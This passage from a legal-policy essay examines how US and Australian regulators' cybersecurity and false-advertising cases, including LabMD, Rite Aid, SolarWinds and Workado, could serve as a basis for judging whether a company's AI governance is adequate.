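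In the court's view, however, the FTC must ground its claim in a well-established policy found in the Constitution, a statute or the common law, as well as showing injury. The court found such a policy here in the law of negligence. The Third Circuit had left open whether the three elements are sufficient. If other courts adopt the stricter reading, the FTC would have to connect each AI harm to a duty that the law already recognises. That should be possible for a physical injury caused by careless design, but harder for a companion chatbot that keeps a lonely user talking all night.

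LabMD won because the FTC's order was too vague to enforce. The judges imagined the FTC going to court to enforce it, claiming that LabMD's security programme lacked some measure, x. The FTC's expert would testify that any reasonable programme includes x, and LabMD's equally qualified expert would disagree. The order would give the judge no standard for deciding between them, so the FTC could not prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence. If the judge ordered LabMD to adopt x anyway, the FTC could return to ask for y and then z, until the court was running the company.

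In RI Advice, Justice Rofe accepted that a court could decide what is adequate with the help of experts. A court can do that when it judges past conduct. In LabMD, however, the Eleventh Circuit was reviewing an order, and a company under an order has to know in advance what it can be penalised for. In 2018 the penalty was up to US$41,484 for each violation, or each day of a continuing one. Wyndham and LabMD are consistent because "reasonable" can be clear enough for a legal duty and still too vague for an order.

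Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) pointed out that most of the FTC's existing data security orders contained similar wording. The agency responded by writing more detailed orders. Of the 14 later orders that the Atlantic Council examined, 12 required regular penetration tests and six required multi-factor authentication. Some measures addressed the company's particular failure, such as automatic software updates for the device maker D-Link. But the orders also kept the old requirement to identify risks and design safeguards against them, which a company could still attack as too vague. The companies had all agreed to their orders, so none asked a court to rule on this.

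An order to run a "reasonable AI safety programme" would have the same weakness as the LabMD order. The FTC's proposed order against Illusory Systems, which runs a service for moving digital assets between blockchains, may be a better model. According to Inside Privacy, it would require the company to have a way to quickly pause or limit any system that can take irrevocable actions if that system "exhibits unexpected behavior". A judge could check whether the pause control exists, even if people disagreed about what "unexpected" means.

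### Whether settlements make law

Becker (2020), in *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice*, counted only one FTC data security case that had not ended in a settlement. If he is right, almost everything companies know about "reasonable" security under Section 5 comes from untested allegations.

Solove and Hartzog argue that the settlements nevertheless work like common law, the body of rules that judges build from case to case. The FTC publishes its complaints and orders and rarely contradicts earlier ones. Privacy lawyers study them closely before advising clients. Toby Levin, a former FTC attorney, told Solove and Hartzog that the agency means each order as a message to every company doing something similar. They concede that the settlements do not formally bind anyone but the parties, and that a company may settle to avoid publicity even if it could have won.

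ICLE's *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC “Common Law”* objects that fifty-odd separate settlements are not common law in the usual sense, and that ordinary litigation would probably have produced different rules. Truth on the Market's *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go* (2020) similarly argues that common law consists of general principles that courts refine by building on earlier decisions. A settlement mostly shows that one company preferred accepting the order to litigating, and LabMD, which did litigate, was out of business by the time it won.

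The FTC Act favours the critics. The agency can seek a civil penalty from a company that knowingly does what the FTC has already held unfair in a case against someone else, but Congress excluded cases that ended in consent orders. Even when the earlier case was contested, the new defendant can dispute both the facts and the finding of unfairness. The Third Circuit agreed with Wyndham that earlier consent orders were "of little use" for working out the specific requirements, although it thought the FTC's complaints gave useful warning.

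Settlements are therefore a good guide to what the FTC will allege, but they are weak evidence of how a court would rule, weaker even than the Australian judgments on agreed facts.

*Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (Hurwitz, 2016) suggests that the FTC could avoid part of the problem by treating the lack of a security policy as the unfair practice. Both the company and a court can easily tell whether a policy exists. The same approach would work for AI, although a company could comply by adopting a policy that requires very little.

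### Illuminate: 10.1 million students and no federal fine

Illuminate Education sells software to schools and stores their students' records. In late December 2021, a hacker got into its databases with the login of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier. The hacker accessed the personal data of 10.1 million students, including health-related information. The FTC alleged that a vendor had warned Illuminate about many vulnerabilities in January 2020, that the company had not adequately fixed them, and that it kept student data in plain text until at least January 2022. The FTC also alleged that Illuminate took nearly two years to tell some school districts about the breach.

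This is a strong case under the unfairness test. Students could not choose their school's software, let alone audit it, and deleting a former employee's account costs almost nothing. The FTC proposed a settlement order with Illuminate in December 2025 and made it final on 5 June 2026, according to EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026). After public comments, the FTC added a ban on collecting data that Illuminate does not reasonably need. The order contains no fine and lasts ten years instead of the twenty that was the FTC's longstanding policy.

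Three states did obtain money over the same breach. Marashlian (2025), in *FTC's Proposed Consent Order With Illuminate Education*, reports a US$5.1 million settlement announced on 6 November 2025, with US$3.25 million going to California, US$1.7 million to New York and US$150,000 to Connecticut. California's share is about US$7.50 for each of the roughly 434,000 students affected there. California and Connecticut were enforcing their student privacy laws for the first time.

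Marashlian sees the FTC's order as lenient, with general requirements where the states demanded specific controls. The claim that the requirements were general seems overstated, since Inside Privacy lists multi-factor authentication and periodic reviews of access among the FTC's terms. The FTC also had little choice about the fine.

Section 5 carries no civil penalty for a first violation. To seek a civil penalty, the FTC needs a breach of an existing order, a knowing breach of an FTC rule, or a knowing repeat of conduct that it condemned in an earlier contested case. The FTC has no general rule on data security, and Illuminate was not under an order. Illuminate is now under one, and each violation of it could bring a penalty of up to US$51,744.

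Until 2021 the FTC could also obtain money under Section 13(b) of the Act, which lets it ask a federal court for an injunction. For decades, courts hearing these cases ordered companies to repay consumers or give up their profits. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a lower court had ordered a payday lender to pay US$1.27 billion, and the Supreme Court held unanimously that Section 13(b) does not authorise courts to order such payments.

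The Act still allows consumer redress under another section. But unless the company broke a rule, the FTC must first win a final order and then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Careless security seldom meets that standard, and most careless AI development wouldn't either. A company can agree to pay as part of a settlement, but the FTC has less leverage to make it do so.

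An AI company facing its first Section 5 case should therefore expect an order and years of supervision, and probably no federal fine. The larger financial risk may come from state attorneys general.

### One harmful answer from a chatbot

The FTC has already treated AI errors as an unfair practice, in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers. A case against the maker of a general-purpose chatbot would be harder. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that two of her medicines are safe to take together, and she spends a week in hospital as a result.

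A week in hospital is a substantial injury to her. But Section 5 prohibits unfair acts and practices, so the FTC would need to identify something the company did, such as releasing the chatbot without testing its answers about medicines, and show that this caused her injury or was likely to injure people. It could ask the chatbot the same question a thousand times and count the wrong answers. The error rate would not have to be high. In 1984 the FTC held that International Harvester had acted unfairly by not properly warning farmers that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors. Very few people had been hurt, but the injuries were terrible and a warning would have cost little.

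Unavoidable injury is harder to show here than in a data breach. The woman could have read the leaflet or asked a pharmacist, and the company probably displayed a notice that answers may be wrong. The FTC could reply that a confident answer gave her no reason to check, especially if the company had advertised the chatbot for health questions. The agency's current chair, Andrew Ferguson, might be hard to persuade. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson dissented from the 2024 order against the AI writing service Rytr, arguing that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury.

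The benefits are probably the hardest element. Wyndham's guests gained nothing from having their card numbers stored in readable text, but the same chatbot gives correct answers to many other people, some of whom have nobody else to ask late at night. They would lose those answers if it refused every question about medicines. The FTC would do best to compare the company's conduct with using a specific safeguard, rather than with offering no chatbot. If the company could have cheaply checked such answers against a standard database of drug interactions, its users would have kept nearly all the benefit, and the FTC should win. If the only known fix would make the chatbot refuse thousands of harmless questions for every dangerous answer it prevented, the FTC would probably lose.

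## What adequate AI governance could be measured against

To win the case about the chatbot and the medicines, the FTC would have to name a safeguard that the company should have used. Regulators in the security cases could usually do this, because experts had been giving the same advice about patches and passwords for years. There is no comparable set of safeguards for AI that most specialists accept. Even so, the FTC has brought one case of this kind, against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, and its allegations required very little AI expertise.

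### Rite Aid's facial recognition

Rite Aid used facial recognition in some of its stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. According to the complaint the FTC (2023) filed that December, the company had a database of at least tens of thousands of people, and many of the pictures came from security cameras or employees' phones. When a store camera picked up a face that seemed to match, the system sent an alert to employees' phones. For most people in the database, employees had instructions to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

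Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees recorded thousands of false matches by the system. One picture uploaded in the Bronx in May 2020 had set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99 per cent of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Employees at another store called the police about a Black woman whom the system had matched to a picture of, in their words, "a white lady with blonde hair".

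The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had "failed to take reasonable measures to prevent harm to consumers" and listed five failures, most of which closely resemble the security failures FIIG admitted.

| What the FTC alleged about Rite Aid | Details in the complaint | What FIIG admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Did not consider the risks to shoppers | An internal presentation named one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance" | No close counterpart, since FIIG knew its risks |
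| Did not test accuracy before using the system | Never asked either vendor for test results, and did not measure false matches during its pilot | Never scanned its network for weaknesses |
| Used poor images | Its policy required even lighting and a clear view of the face, but employees often added blurry or badly lit pictures | Did not fully carry out its own security policies |
| Did not train or oversee staff | Almost never checked that employees had done the one to two hours of training, which said little or nothing about false matches | Told new staff that policies existed and sent two emails |
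| Did not monitor results | Employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts, although its policy required one for each | Did not check security alerts daily |

The FTC did not specify in its list how accurate Rite Aid's system should have been. Any specific limit on errors would have been hard to defend, because specialists could dispute it and the right figure probably depends on whether a match leads to a closer look or a call to the police. The FTC avoided this problem by alleging that Rite Aid had not tried to find out the system's error rate.

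It also showed, without running the software, that the system was unreliable. Rite Aid's records contained more than 2,000 alerts that placed the same person in distant cities within a short time. Most of these had to be wrong, because nobody could have travelled that far so quickly.

Testing would also have had to measure accuracy separately for different groups of people, because a system can be accurate overall and still make more mistakes with some groups. Many facial recognition systems make more mistakes with Black and Asian faces, and with women's. Rite Aid never checked whether its own system did, although about 60 per cent of the stores using it were in areas where white people were not the largest group, compared with about 20 per cent of all its stores.

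No court tested these allegations. ABC7's *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores* reports that Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology, but said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations. Rite Aid was also unusually exposed as a defendant, because it had been under an FTC data security order since 2010, which the agency accused it of breaking, and had filed for bankruptcy two months before the complaint.

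Facial recognition is also easier to check than most AI, because a match is either right or wrong and an employee can often tell which by looking at the two pictures. Nobody can check as quickly whether a chatbot gave a lonely teenager good advice.

### Four possible benchmarks

A regulator that wanted more to measure against than the Rite Aid complaint could use published standards. The best-known American one is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It is voluntary and sorts its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets it.

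The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is for companies that develop models, not those that only use them. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models. Several of the largest developers have also published their own safety frameworks, which typically describe dangerous abilities to test for and the protections a model needs if it has them.

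| Benchmark | What a court could find missing | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | An inventory of AI systems, monitoring after release, a way to switch a system off | How much risk is acceptable and how often to test |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A written AI policy, an assessment of the system's effects on people, internal audits, a document explaining which of the standard's controls the company adopted | How accurate or safe any particular system has to be |
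| EU code of practice | Documentation of the model and, for the most powerful ones, a safety framework and a risk report before release | Much of the decision about what risk is acceptable, which the developer makes under its own criteria |
| A developer's own framework | A test, review or report that the framework promised before release | Whether the tests and protections were good enough |

All of these are vaguer than the list in FIIG. A judge can easily decide whether a company has an inventory of its AI systems, but would find it much harder to decide whether testing a credit model twice a year is adequate. None of the four documents would settle that question, and the NIST framework says its suggested actions are not a checklist.

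An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would help a defendant less than it might expect. The auditor examines how the company manages AI and does not certify that a given model works. A certified lender could still have an inaccurate credit model, much as a company with an approved security policy can have an unpatched server. The certificate might even help the regulator, because the company would have told its auditor in writing which controls it uses.

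Developers' own frameworks have the clearest legal force in California, where a large developer risks a penalty for departing from the one it published. Elsewhere, falsely claiming to follow a framework could be a deceptive practice. But a framework binds only the company that wrote it, so it would be little help in judging what a competitor, or a hospital that bought the model, should have done.

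For companies that only use AI, NIST's framework and the ISO standard are therefore the more likely benchmarks. They could carry more weight if regulators refer to them in general terms, as one Australian regulator has begun to do.

### What Australian regulators told boards in 2026

On 30 April 2026 the prudential regulator, APRA (2026), wrote to the banks, insurers and pension fund trustees it supervises about their use of AI. In late 2025 it had examined a group of the largest, which were already using or trying out AI to sort insurance claims, process loan applications and detect fraud. Most accepted that existing standards applied to AI, but few had turned those standards into working controls. APRA also found boards relying too much on vendor presentations.

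The letter reads at times like a draft of the missing list. As a minimum, APRA expects:

- an inventory of AI tools and what the company uses them for
- a person responsible for each system from design until the company retires it
- human involvement in high-risk decisions
- training on the limits and misuse of AI
- risk assessments before release and throughout the system's life, with continuous monitoring
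- "globally recognised control frameworks", which APRA does not name

It added that it would consider enforcement where a company failed to manage AI risks in proportion to its size, scale and complexity. This is close to the adequacy standard in the licence cases. The letter is not law, but a bank that ignored it would struggle to claim it had no warning. Wyndham had the same difficulty after the FTC published its guide for businesses.

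ASIC's *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* (2026) followed on 8 May. It cites the FIIG judgment, but it is mostly about attackers' use of AI rather than the way companies run their own. New AI models help attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster, so ASIC told licensees to strengthen ordinary defences, for example by patching promptly, limiting who has access to what, and practising their response to an attack. ASIC said that "these are not new expectations", and Nayyar (2026), in *Cyber and AI*, described the advice as going "back to the future".

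A company can have good security without good AI governance. A bank could install every patch within a day, keep out every intruder, and still use a lending model that rejects applicants it should approve. ASIC's letter comes close to this problem in only one line, where ASIC asks boards to oversee how the company assesses emerging risks, "including those from AI".

ASIC's letter advised boards to rely on test results, audit findings and independent checks, and not only on assurances from management. This advice applies more widely, for example to Rite Aid, whose executives would have had no such evidence to show.

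The two regulators then met more than 380 organisations at nine roundtables in June and July. The joint summary, APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), is again mainly about cyber attacks, although it also mentions unintended actions by AI agents. It suggests that boards ask whether the company has decided in advance who can order a shutdown, a question that would apply equally well to the company's own AI. The paper treats it as a priority gap if directors would be debating this for the first time during an incident.

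ASIC has addressed companies' own AI more directly elsewhere. In a review of licensees, ASIC (2024) warned that they might adopt more complex AI faster than they updated their controls. ASIC's enforcement priorities for 2027 include consumer harm from "poorly implemented technologies, including AI and automated systems". It has not yet explained what good implementation involves in anything like the detail of the FIIG list.

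### Can a court judge something nobody can fully fix?

One could object that no such list is possible yet. If FIIG had patched the EternalBlue flaw, a scan could have confirmed that this flaw was fixed. A developer whose chatbot encourages self-harm can train the model on better answers and retest the old prompts, but it cannot get the same confirmation, because a user who words the request differently, or reaches the subject after an hour of conversation, may still get the old kind of answer.

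More testing helps only up to a point. If a developer tries 1,000 prompts and gets no dangerous answers, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent. That still allows for up to about 3,000 dangerous answers in a million similar conversations. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble what users type, which is difficult to ensure.

Test results also go out of date as the developer updates the model, the company using it changes the model's instructions, and customers ask about other things. APRA wrote in its letter that one-off and sample-based checks are "ill suited" to models that learn, adapt and degrade over time. On this view, by the time a court ruled on what counted as adequate AI testing in 2026, specialists would have abandoned the practice it described.

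The objection is right about the technology, but it holds AI companies to a higher standard than the courts applied to FIIG. The Federal Court of Australia accepted that the duty to provide services efficiently, honestly and fairly does not require perfection. FIIG admitted that it had not done certain things, such as checking its alerts daily. A court can already decide the same sort of question about AI, such as whether the company tested the system before release, kept logs, had people review important decisions, and followed its own policy.

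Security standards also go out of date. FIIG's list allowed 30 days for a critical patch, and three months after the judgment ASIC was discussing the difficulties of daily patching. A company that met the FIIG standard in 2023 might well fall short now. Courts handle this by judging a company against what was reasonable at the time, and they could do the same for AI.

This reply works better for some controls than others. It is easy to check whether logs exist, but human review is harder to judge, as Rite Aid shows. An employee always made the final decision to remove someone from a store. But the FTC alleged that the alerts generally left out the system's confidence score, and that nobody had taught employees how to compare two faces. When the instructions in an alert were only to observe someone or offer customer service, employees recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing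 them. A court would need to look at what the reviewers saw and how often they overruled the system, not just whether the company had reviewers.

The amount of testing is harder still to judge. A company that did none is in Rite Aid's position, but one that ran a thousand tests when a careful competitor ran fifty thousand could fairly say that no standard required more. The court would have to choose between experts, as Justice Rofe expected in RI Advice, and the experts would have less settled practice to draw on. For now, the law can probably deal with AI companies that did almost nothing or ignored their own rules. I expect it to struggle with those that made a serious but mediocre effort.

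### A lender that refuses the wrong people for eight months

Suppose an Australian lender, which APRA does not supervise because it is not a bank, uses an AI model to decide car loan applications. In January the lender installs an update that makes the model count only one wage for people with two jobs. The model refuses 2,000 people a month, 500 of whom meet the lender's own criteria. By the end of August it has wrongly refused 4,000 people loans averaging A$20,000 each, a total of A$80 million.

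The lender would hold a credit licence, which is different from the licence FIIG held, but the National Consumer Credit Protection Act imposes similar duties, including having adequate resources and risk management. A court would probably start from the five factors from the FIIG case, some of which fit this case better than others.

The lender's size and resources matter as FIIG's did, since a company that can afford to automate all its decisions can usually afford to check some of them. The magnitude and consequences of the risk are even more relevant to the lender. An applicant refused by mistake may take a more expensive loan elsewhere or lose a job that requires a car, and the model repeats the mistake with every similar applicant until someone notices.

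The other factors need adapting. FIIG held passports and tax file numbers, so the sensitivity of its data called for stronger security. The lender holds payslips and bank statements, but the problem is that it misread them, not that someone stole them. It also holds no assets for the people it refuses, so a court would have to look at the value of the loans instead. Contractual promises may not apply at all, because Baker McKenzie's *Australia landmark penalty for cyber security failures* (2026) describes this factor as the licensee's obligations to its clients, and most of the people this lender harmed never became clients.

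ASIC would have a simpler case if it relied on the lender's written policy. Suppose the policy required an employee to recheck 5 per cent of refusals by hand each month, but the employee who did this left in December and nobody replaced her. ASIC could prove that from the policy and staff records, without an expert on credit models. It could also argue that the breach began in December, before the faulty update had caused any refusals.

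The missed checks would almost certainly have caught the error. Five per cent of 2,000 refusals is 100 files a month, and about 25 of those would have been wrong. The chance that 100 randomly chosen files would include no wrong refusals is less than one in a trillion. Even if the model had wrongly refused only 20 people a month, there would have been about a 64 per cent chance of checking at least one of their files in the first month. This assumes that the employee would have spotted the second wage, but it was in the payslips. FIIG's admission was weaker. According to ASIC, FIIG accepted only that following its own policies could have led to earlier detection and prevented some or all of the theft.

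The lender could still argue that the policy was stricter than the law required and that other checks covered the same risk. Justice Halley's view that there is no "one true path" to reasonable steps would help this defence, although he was interpreting the Privacy Act. The defence would depend on what the other checks were. Lenders watch for borrowers who fail to repay, because that costs them money. But people who are wrongly refused never borrow, so they don't appear in the repayment figures, and the model could look excellent throughout the eight months while wrongly refusing people.

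Without a written policy, ASIC would have to prove what a competent lender would have done. It could cite the checks APRA expects of banks, but a small lender would reply that APRA's expectations were not addressed to it. A chart showing that approvals for people with two jobs fell sharply in the week of the update might be more persuasive. An expert could then say that someone should have been monitoring approvals, even if there was no settled view on how to test AI.

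## False statements about security and about AI

Suppose the same lender had told applicants on its website that an employee rechecked 5 per cent of refusals every month. Nobody did this after December, so the statement would have been false from January. ASIC could have proved that with a copy of the web page and the staff records.

Like FIIG's written policies, a company's public statement gives the regulator a standard that the company set for itself and can hardly call too strict. American regulators therefore often add a claim of deception to a claim about poor security. The FTC did so against Wyndham and over Illuminate's security promises to schools.

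The advantage is smaller if the statement was vague. If a company promised "industry standard practices", experts still have to establish what the industry does. The statement must also matter to the people it was meant for, or at least to people who could read it. The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive, but the SEC has to show intent or recklessness for its most serious fraud charges, and negligence for some lesser ones.

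### SolarWinds and its security chief

SolarWinds sells software that companies and governments use to manage their networks. In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update to its Orion product, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. The hackers then broke into far fewer of them, including dozens of companies and at least nine government agencies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Guts SEC Case Against SolarWinds Over Cyber Practices*. Many experts blame Russia's foreign intelligence service. SolarWinds told investors about the attack on 14 December 2020, two days after learning of it, and its shares lost about a quarter of their value over the next two days.

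The SEC sued SolarWinds and Timothy Brown, its head of security, on 30 October 2023. This was the SEC's first cybersecurity case against a chief information security officer. It was also the first time the SEC had alleged intentional fraud in a case about cybersecurity disclosures, as Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement* (2024) points out.

The complaint focused on a "Security Statement" that SolarWinds published on its website, in which the company said it enforced strong passwords, limited what each employee could access, developed its software securely and used NIST's cybersecurity framework. The SEC compared this with what employees had written to each other. In 2018 an engineer warned that the company's remote access system was "not very secure". Brown wrote in a presentation that the company's security left critical assets "in a very vulnerable state".

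### The ruling of July 2024

SolarWinds and Brown asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Paul Engelmayer had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true, as the Third Circuit had in Wyndham, but he threw out most of the claims on 18 July 2024.

The judge let the SEC continue with its fraud claim over the Security Statement because SolarWinds had made specific claims about passwords and access that its own employees had allegedly contradicted. If the SEC was right, some of those claims were "flat falsehoods". SolarWinds argued that it had written the statement for customers, not investors. The judge replied that anyone could read it on the website, so it was part of the information available to investors. Brown remained a defendant on this claim because he had allegedly helped to spread the statement while knowing about the problems.

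Engelmayer rejected the fraud claims based on SolarWinds's press releases, blog posts and podcasts. He considered the company's general statements there about its commitment to security "corporate puffery", too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

The SEC also thought that SolarWinds' warnings to investors before the attack were too generic. But the company had told investors that its systems were vulnerable to sophisticated attackers, including foreign states. The judge did not think the law required the company to describe its weaknesses in more detail, which might have helped the next attacker.

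In its first report of the attack, SolarWinds wrote that the malicious code could allow an attacker to compromise a customer's server. According to the SEC, the company already knew this had happened to some customers. Engelmayer read the report as a whole and considered how little time the company had had to investigate. Investors had learned from the report that the attack was serious and that thousands of customers might be affected. He wrote that the SEC's criticisms relied on "hindsight and speculation".

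The SEC's most ambitious claim was about internal accounting controls rather than false statements. Listed companies must have such controls, including ones that let people use company assets only with management's permission. The SEC argued that source code is an asset, so a company that cannot keep hackers away from its code lacks the required controls. Engelmayer observed that this reading would also let the SEC regulate the padlocks on a company's storage sheds, and he held that the law is about financial transactions and records.

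A month earlier, the marketing and printing company R.R. Donnelley had agreed to pay US$2.125 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle a case that rested partly on the same theory. A judge rejected that theory the first time a defendant contested it.

The last claim concerned disclosure controls, the procedures that get important information to the people who decide what to tell investors. SolarWinds had a system for rating security incidents, and employees rated two incidents too low. The judge held that two mistakes did not show the system itself was deficient.

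If the accounting controls theory had succeeded, the SEC could have used it against a listed company that gave an AI agent far too much access to its systems, even if the company had said nothing false. For now, the SEC probably needs a false statement, or at least a misleading omission. Another judge could accept the theory, since one trial court's opinion does not bind other trial courts.

### Why the SEC gave up the rest

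The surviving claim never reached trial. SolarWinds and Brown asked for judgment in their favour in April 2025, and on 2 July all three parties told the court they had agreed on a settlement in principle, which they never completed. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case with prejudice, which means it cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC (2025) explained only that it was acting "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case". Neither defendant paid or admitted anything.

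SolarWinds can reasonably call this a vindication. The judge had dismissed most of the case, and the rest looked weaker once the SEC had seen the evidence. In a joint statement of undisputed facts, the SEC accepted that during the relevant period SolarWinds did enforce password complexity, assign access by role, use the NIST framework and test its software for vulnerabilities. These were largely the practices that the SEC had accused it of falsely claiming to follow.

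The dismissal also fits a change of policy. The SEC had new leadership in 2025 and had already announced that it would concentrate on "fraudulent disclosure" in cybersecurity. In *SolarWinds Dismissed*, Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues call the dismissal the most pointed example yet of a move away from subtler disclosure cases, although they acknowledge that the facts turned out better for SolarWinds than the SEC first alleged.

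The failed settlement is the best evidence that policy played a part. If the SEC had only lost confidence in its evidence, it could have accepted whatever SolarWinds had been willing to agree to in July, but it dropped the case and got nothing. Policy is a weaker explanation for the SEC's concessions, because an agency does not usually tell a court that a fact is undisputed if it has good evidence against it. Most likely the case had become so weak that a Commission that disliked it could drop it with little to lose.

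Nobody will now find out whether the Security Statement was false. The SEC's concessions did not settle the question, because a company can enforce password rules on most of its systems and miss an important one. The July 2024 ruling is still useful because SolarWinds contested the law and a judge had to give reasons.

### Four victims that played down the attack

The SEC had more success against companies that the same hackers had broken into. On 22 October 2024 it announced settlements with four technology companies, which paid just under US$7 million in total without admitting wrongdoing.

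| Company | Civil penalty | Statement at fault, according to the SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | US$4 million | Described the risk of a cyberattack as hypothetical, although it knew of two intrusions in which hackers had taken gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | US$1 million | Said that the hackers had read a "limited number" of emails, although it knew that they had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage |
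| Check Point | US$995,000 | Knew of the intrusion but described it and the resulting risks in generic terms |
| Mimecast | US$990,000 | Disclosed the attack, but not what kind of code the hackers had stolen or how many encrypted login credentials they had accessed |

Unisys paid the most, partly because the SEC also found its disclosure controls inadequate. Its statement was the most clearly misleading of the four, because the company said something might happen when it knew it already had. Mimecast's case is less clear, because it had told investors about the attack and the dispute was about how much detail they needed.

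Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They thought the SEC was judging the companies with hindsight and faulting them for details that would not have mattered to investors. Engelmayer had made a similar criticism of the SEC three months earlier, but no judge considered whether it applied to these companies. Uyeda became acting chairman the following January, which gives some support to the policy explanation for the SolarWinds dismissal.

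A company reporting an AI failure would also be tempted to understate it. It might warn that its chatbot "could" give harmful advice after it had confirmed several cases, or mention one leaked conversation when it knew of thousands. The Unisys and Avaya orders suggest that the SEC would object to either statement if the omitted facts would matter to investors. The orders are weaker evidence that a company must describe every technical detail.

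### AI products that did less than advertised

Regulators have applied the law on false statements to AI much more often than they have applied the law on poor practice. In the best-known cases, companies exaggerated what their products could do. All seven cases in this table were settled without an admission of wrongdoing, as is usual.

| Company and regulator | What the company claimed | What the regulator alleged | Result |
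|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (SEC) | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It did not have the AI capabilities it described | US$225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions (SEC) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | US$175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation (SEC) | Its AI took drive-through orders without the need for human order-takers | People had to help with the vast majority of orders | Order to stop breaking the law, no penalty |
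| DoNotPay (FTC) | It offered "the world's first robot lawyer" | It had never tested whether the service performed as well as a lawyer | US$193,000 payment |
| Workado (FTC) | Its tool detected AI-written text with 98 per cent accuracy | It was right 53 per cent of the time on general text | Order to stop unsupported claims, no payment |
| Air AI (FTC) | Buyers of its AI business offers were likely to earn substantial income and could get refunds | The earnings claims lacked support and the refund promises were false | US$18 million judgment and a ban on selling business opportunities |
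| Cox Media Group (FTC) | Its "Active Listening" service used AI to target advertisements based on conversations near people's devices | It did not listen to anyone, and resold email lists at a markup | US$880,000 payment |

The Workado case shows how little a regulator has to prove. The company advertised its AI detector as 98 per cent accurate, but the tool was right only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The FTC did not need to decide how accurate an AI detector should be. DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that Workado had trained the model mainly on academic writing while marketing it for blogs and other everyday text.

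These companies got into trouble for what they said about their AI, not because it was dangerous. Presto's customers got their food, and the case concerned whether AI or people had taken their orders. Cox Media Group is the oddest example, because its product would have been much more alarming if it had worked. But there would have been no deception claim if the company had really listened to people's conversations with their consent and told its advertisers so.

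Some of the other cases over AI claims do involve safety. In comments to the FTC, Sayyed (2026) lists the action against Evolv Technologies among those over claims about AI performance. Evolv sold AI-based scanners that were supposed to detect weapons at school entrances. The FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons, including a knife that someone later used to stab a student. Evolv settled in November 2024 without paying anything, but it had to let some schools cancel their contracts. Even in this case, the violation was the way Evolv marketed the scanners. If it had sold the same scanners and been honest about their error rate, it would not have deceived the schools, but their students would have been no safer.

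The FTC seems likely to keep bringing cases over false claims about AI for now. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the government told the agency to review past investigations and orders that might burden AI innovation. DiResta describes the result as a "dual approach", in which the agency has cut back on enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them.

The Supreme Court's decision in AMG made it much harder for the FTC to obtain money, but the FTC can still seek repayment for customers when a company breaks one of its specific rules on telemarketing and business opportunities. That is why the Air AI judgment could be so large. The FTC has no equivalent rule on exaggerated claims about chatbots, so an AI company that overstates its product's accuracy without also selling a get-rich scheme should expect a result closer to Workado's.

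### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

The FTC's July 2026 proposal on undisclosed steering would extend the law on deception from what companies say about AI to what they train it to do. In its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC starts from the premise that consumers reasonably expect accuracy because AI companies have marketed their systems as designed to give the best answers they can. The FTC quotes the companies' marketing to support this, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026).

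An ordinary mistake is not deception under this theory. The maker of the chatbot that wrongly told a woman her medicines were safe together would not break the law just because the answer was wrong. It could be liable if it had understated how often such errors happen, or had designed the chatbot to put some undisclosed aim ahead of a correct answer. A company can avoid the second problem by telling users about the other aim, but it has to do so clearly and conspicuously, not in its terms of service.

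The FTC's main example of steering is a political one, Colorado's AI Act, which it reads as requiring companies to avoid outputs that might lead to disparate impacts (worse results for some groups than for others). Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the FTC also mentions companies that respond to public pressure or follow their own policy preferences.

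The theory could also apply to some safety measures. A developer that trains a model to withhold instructions for making a pathogen is steering it away from what the user asked for. The FTC would probably lose a case against that developer, since most users expect some refusals and developers announce them. A model that gives a deliberately vague answer, without telling the user that it is withholding something, would be closer to the conduct described in the statement. Developers that use such methods would be wise to disclose them.

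I find the theory weaker than the FTC's earlier AI cases because it usually depends on an implied promise. Sayyed, who supports the principle that AI products get no exemption from Section 5, emphasises claims that are "express" and "falsifiable". Workado's 98 per cent claim was both, whereas "the best answer possible" is much closer to the general statements that Engelmayer called puffery. The FTC could still win, because consumer law covers implied claims, but it would have to show what users understood the company to be promising.

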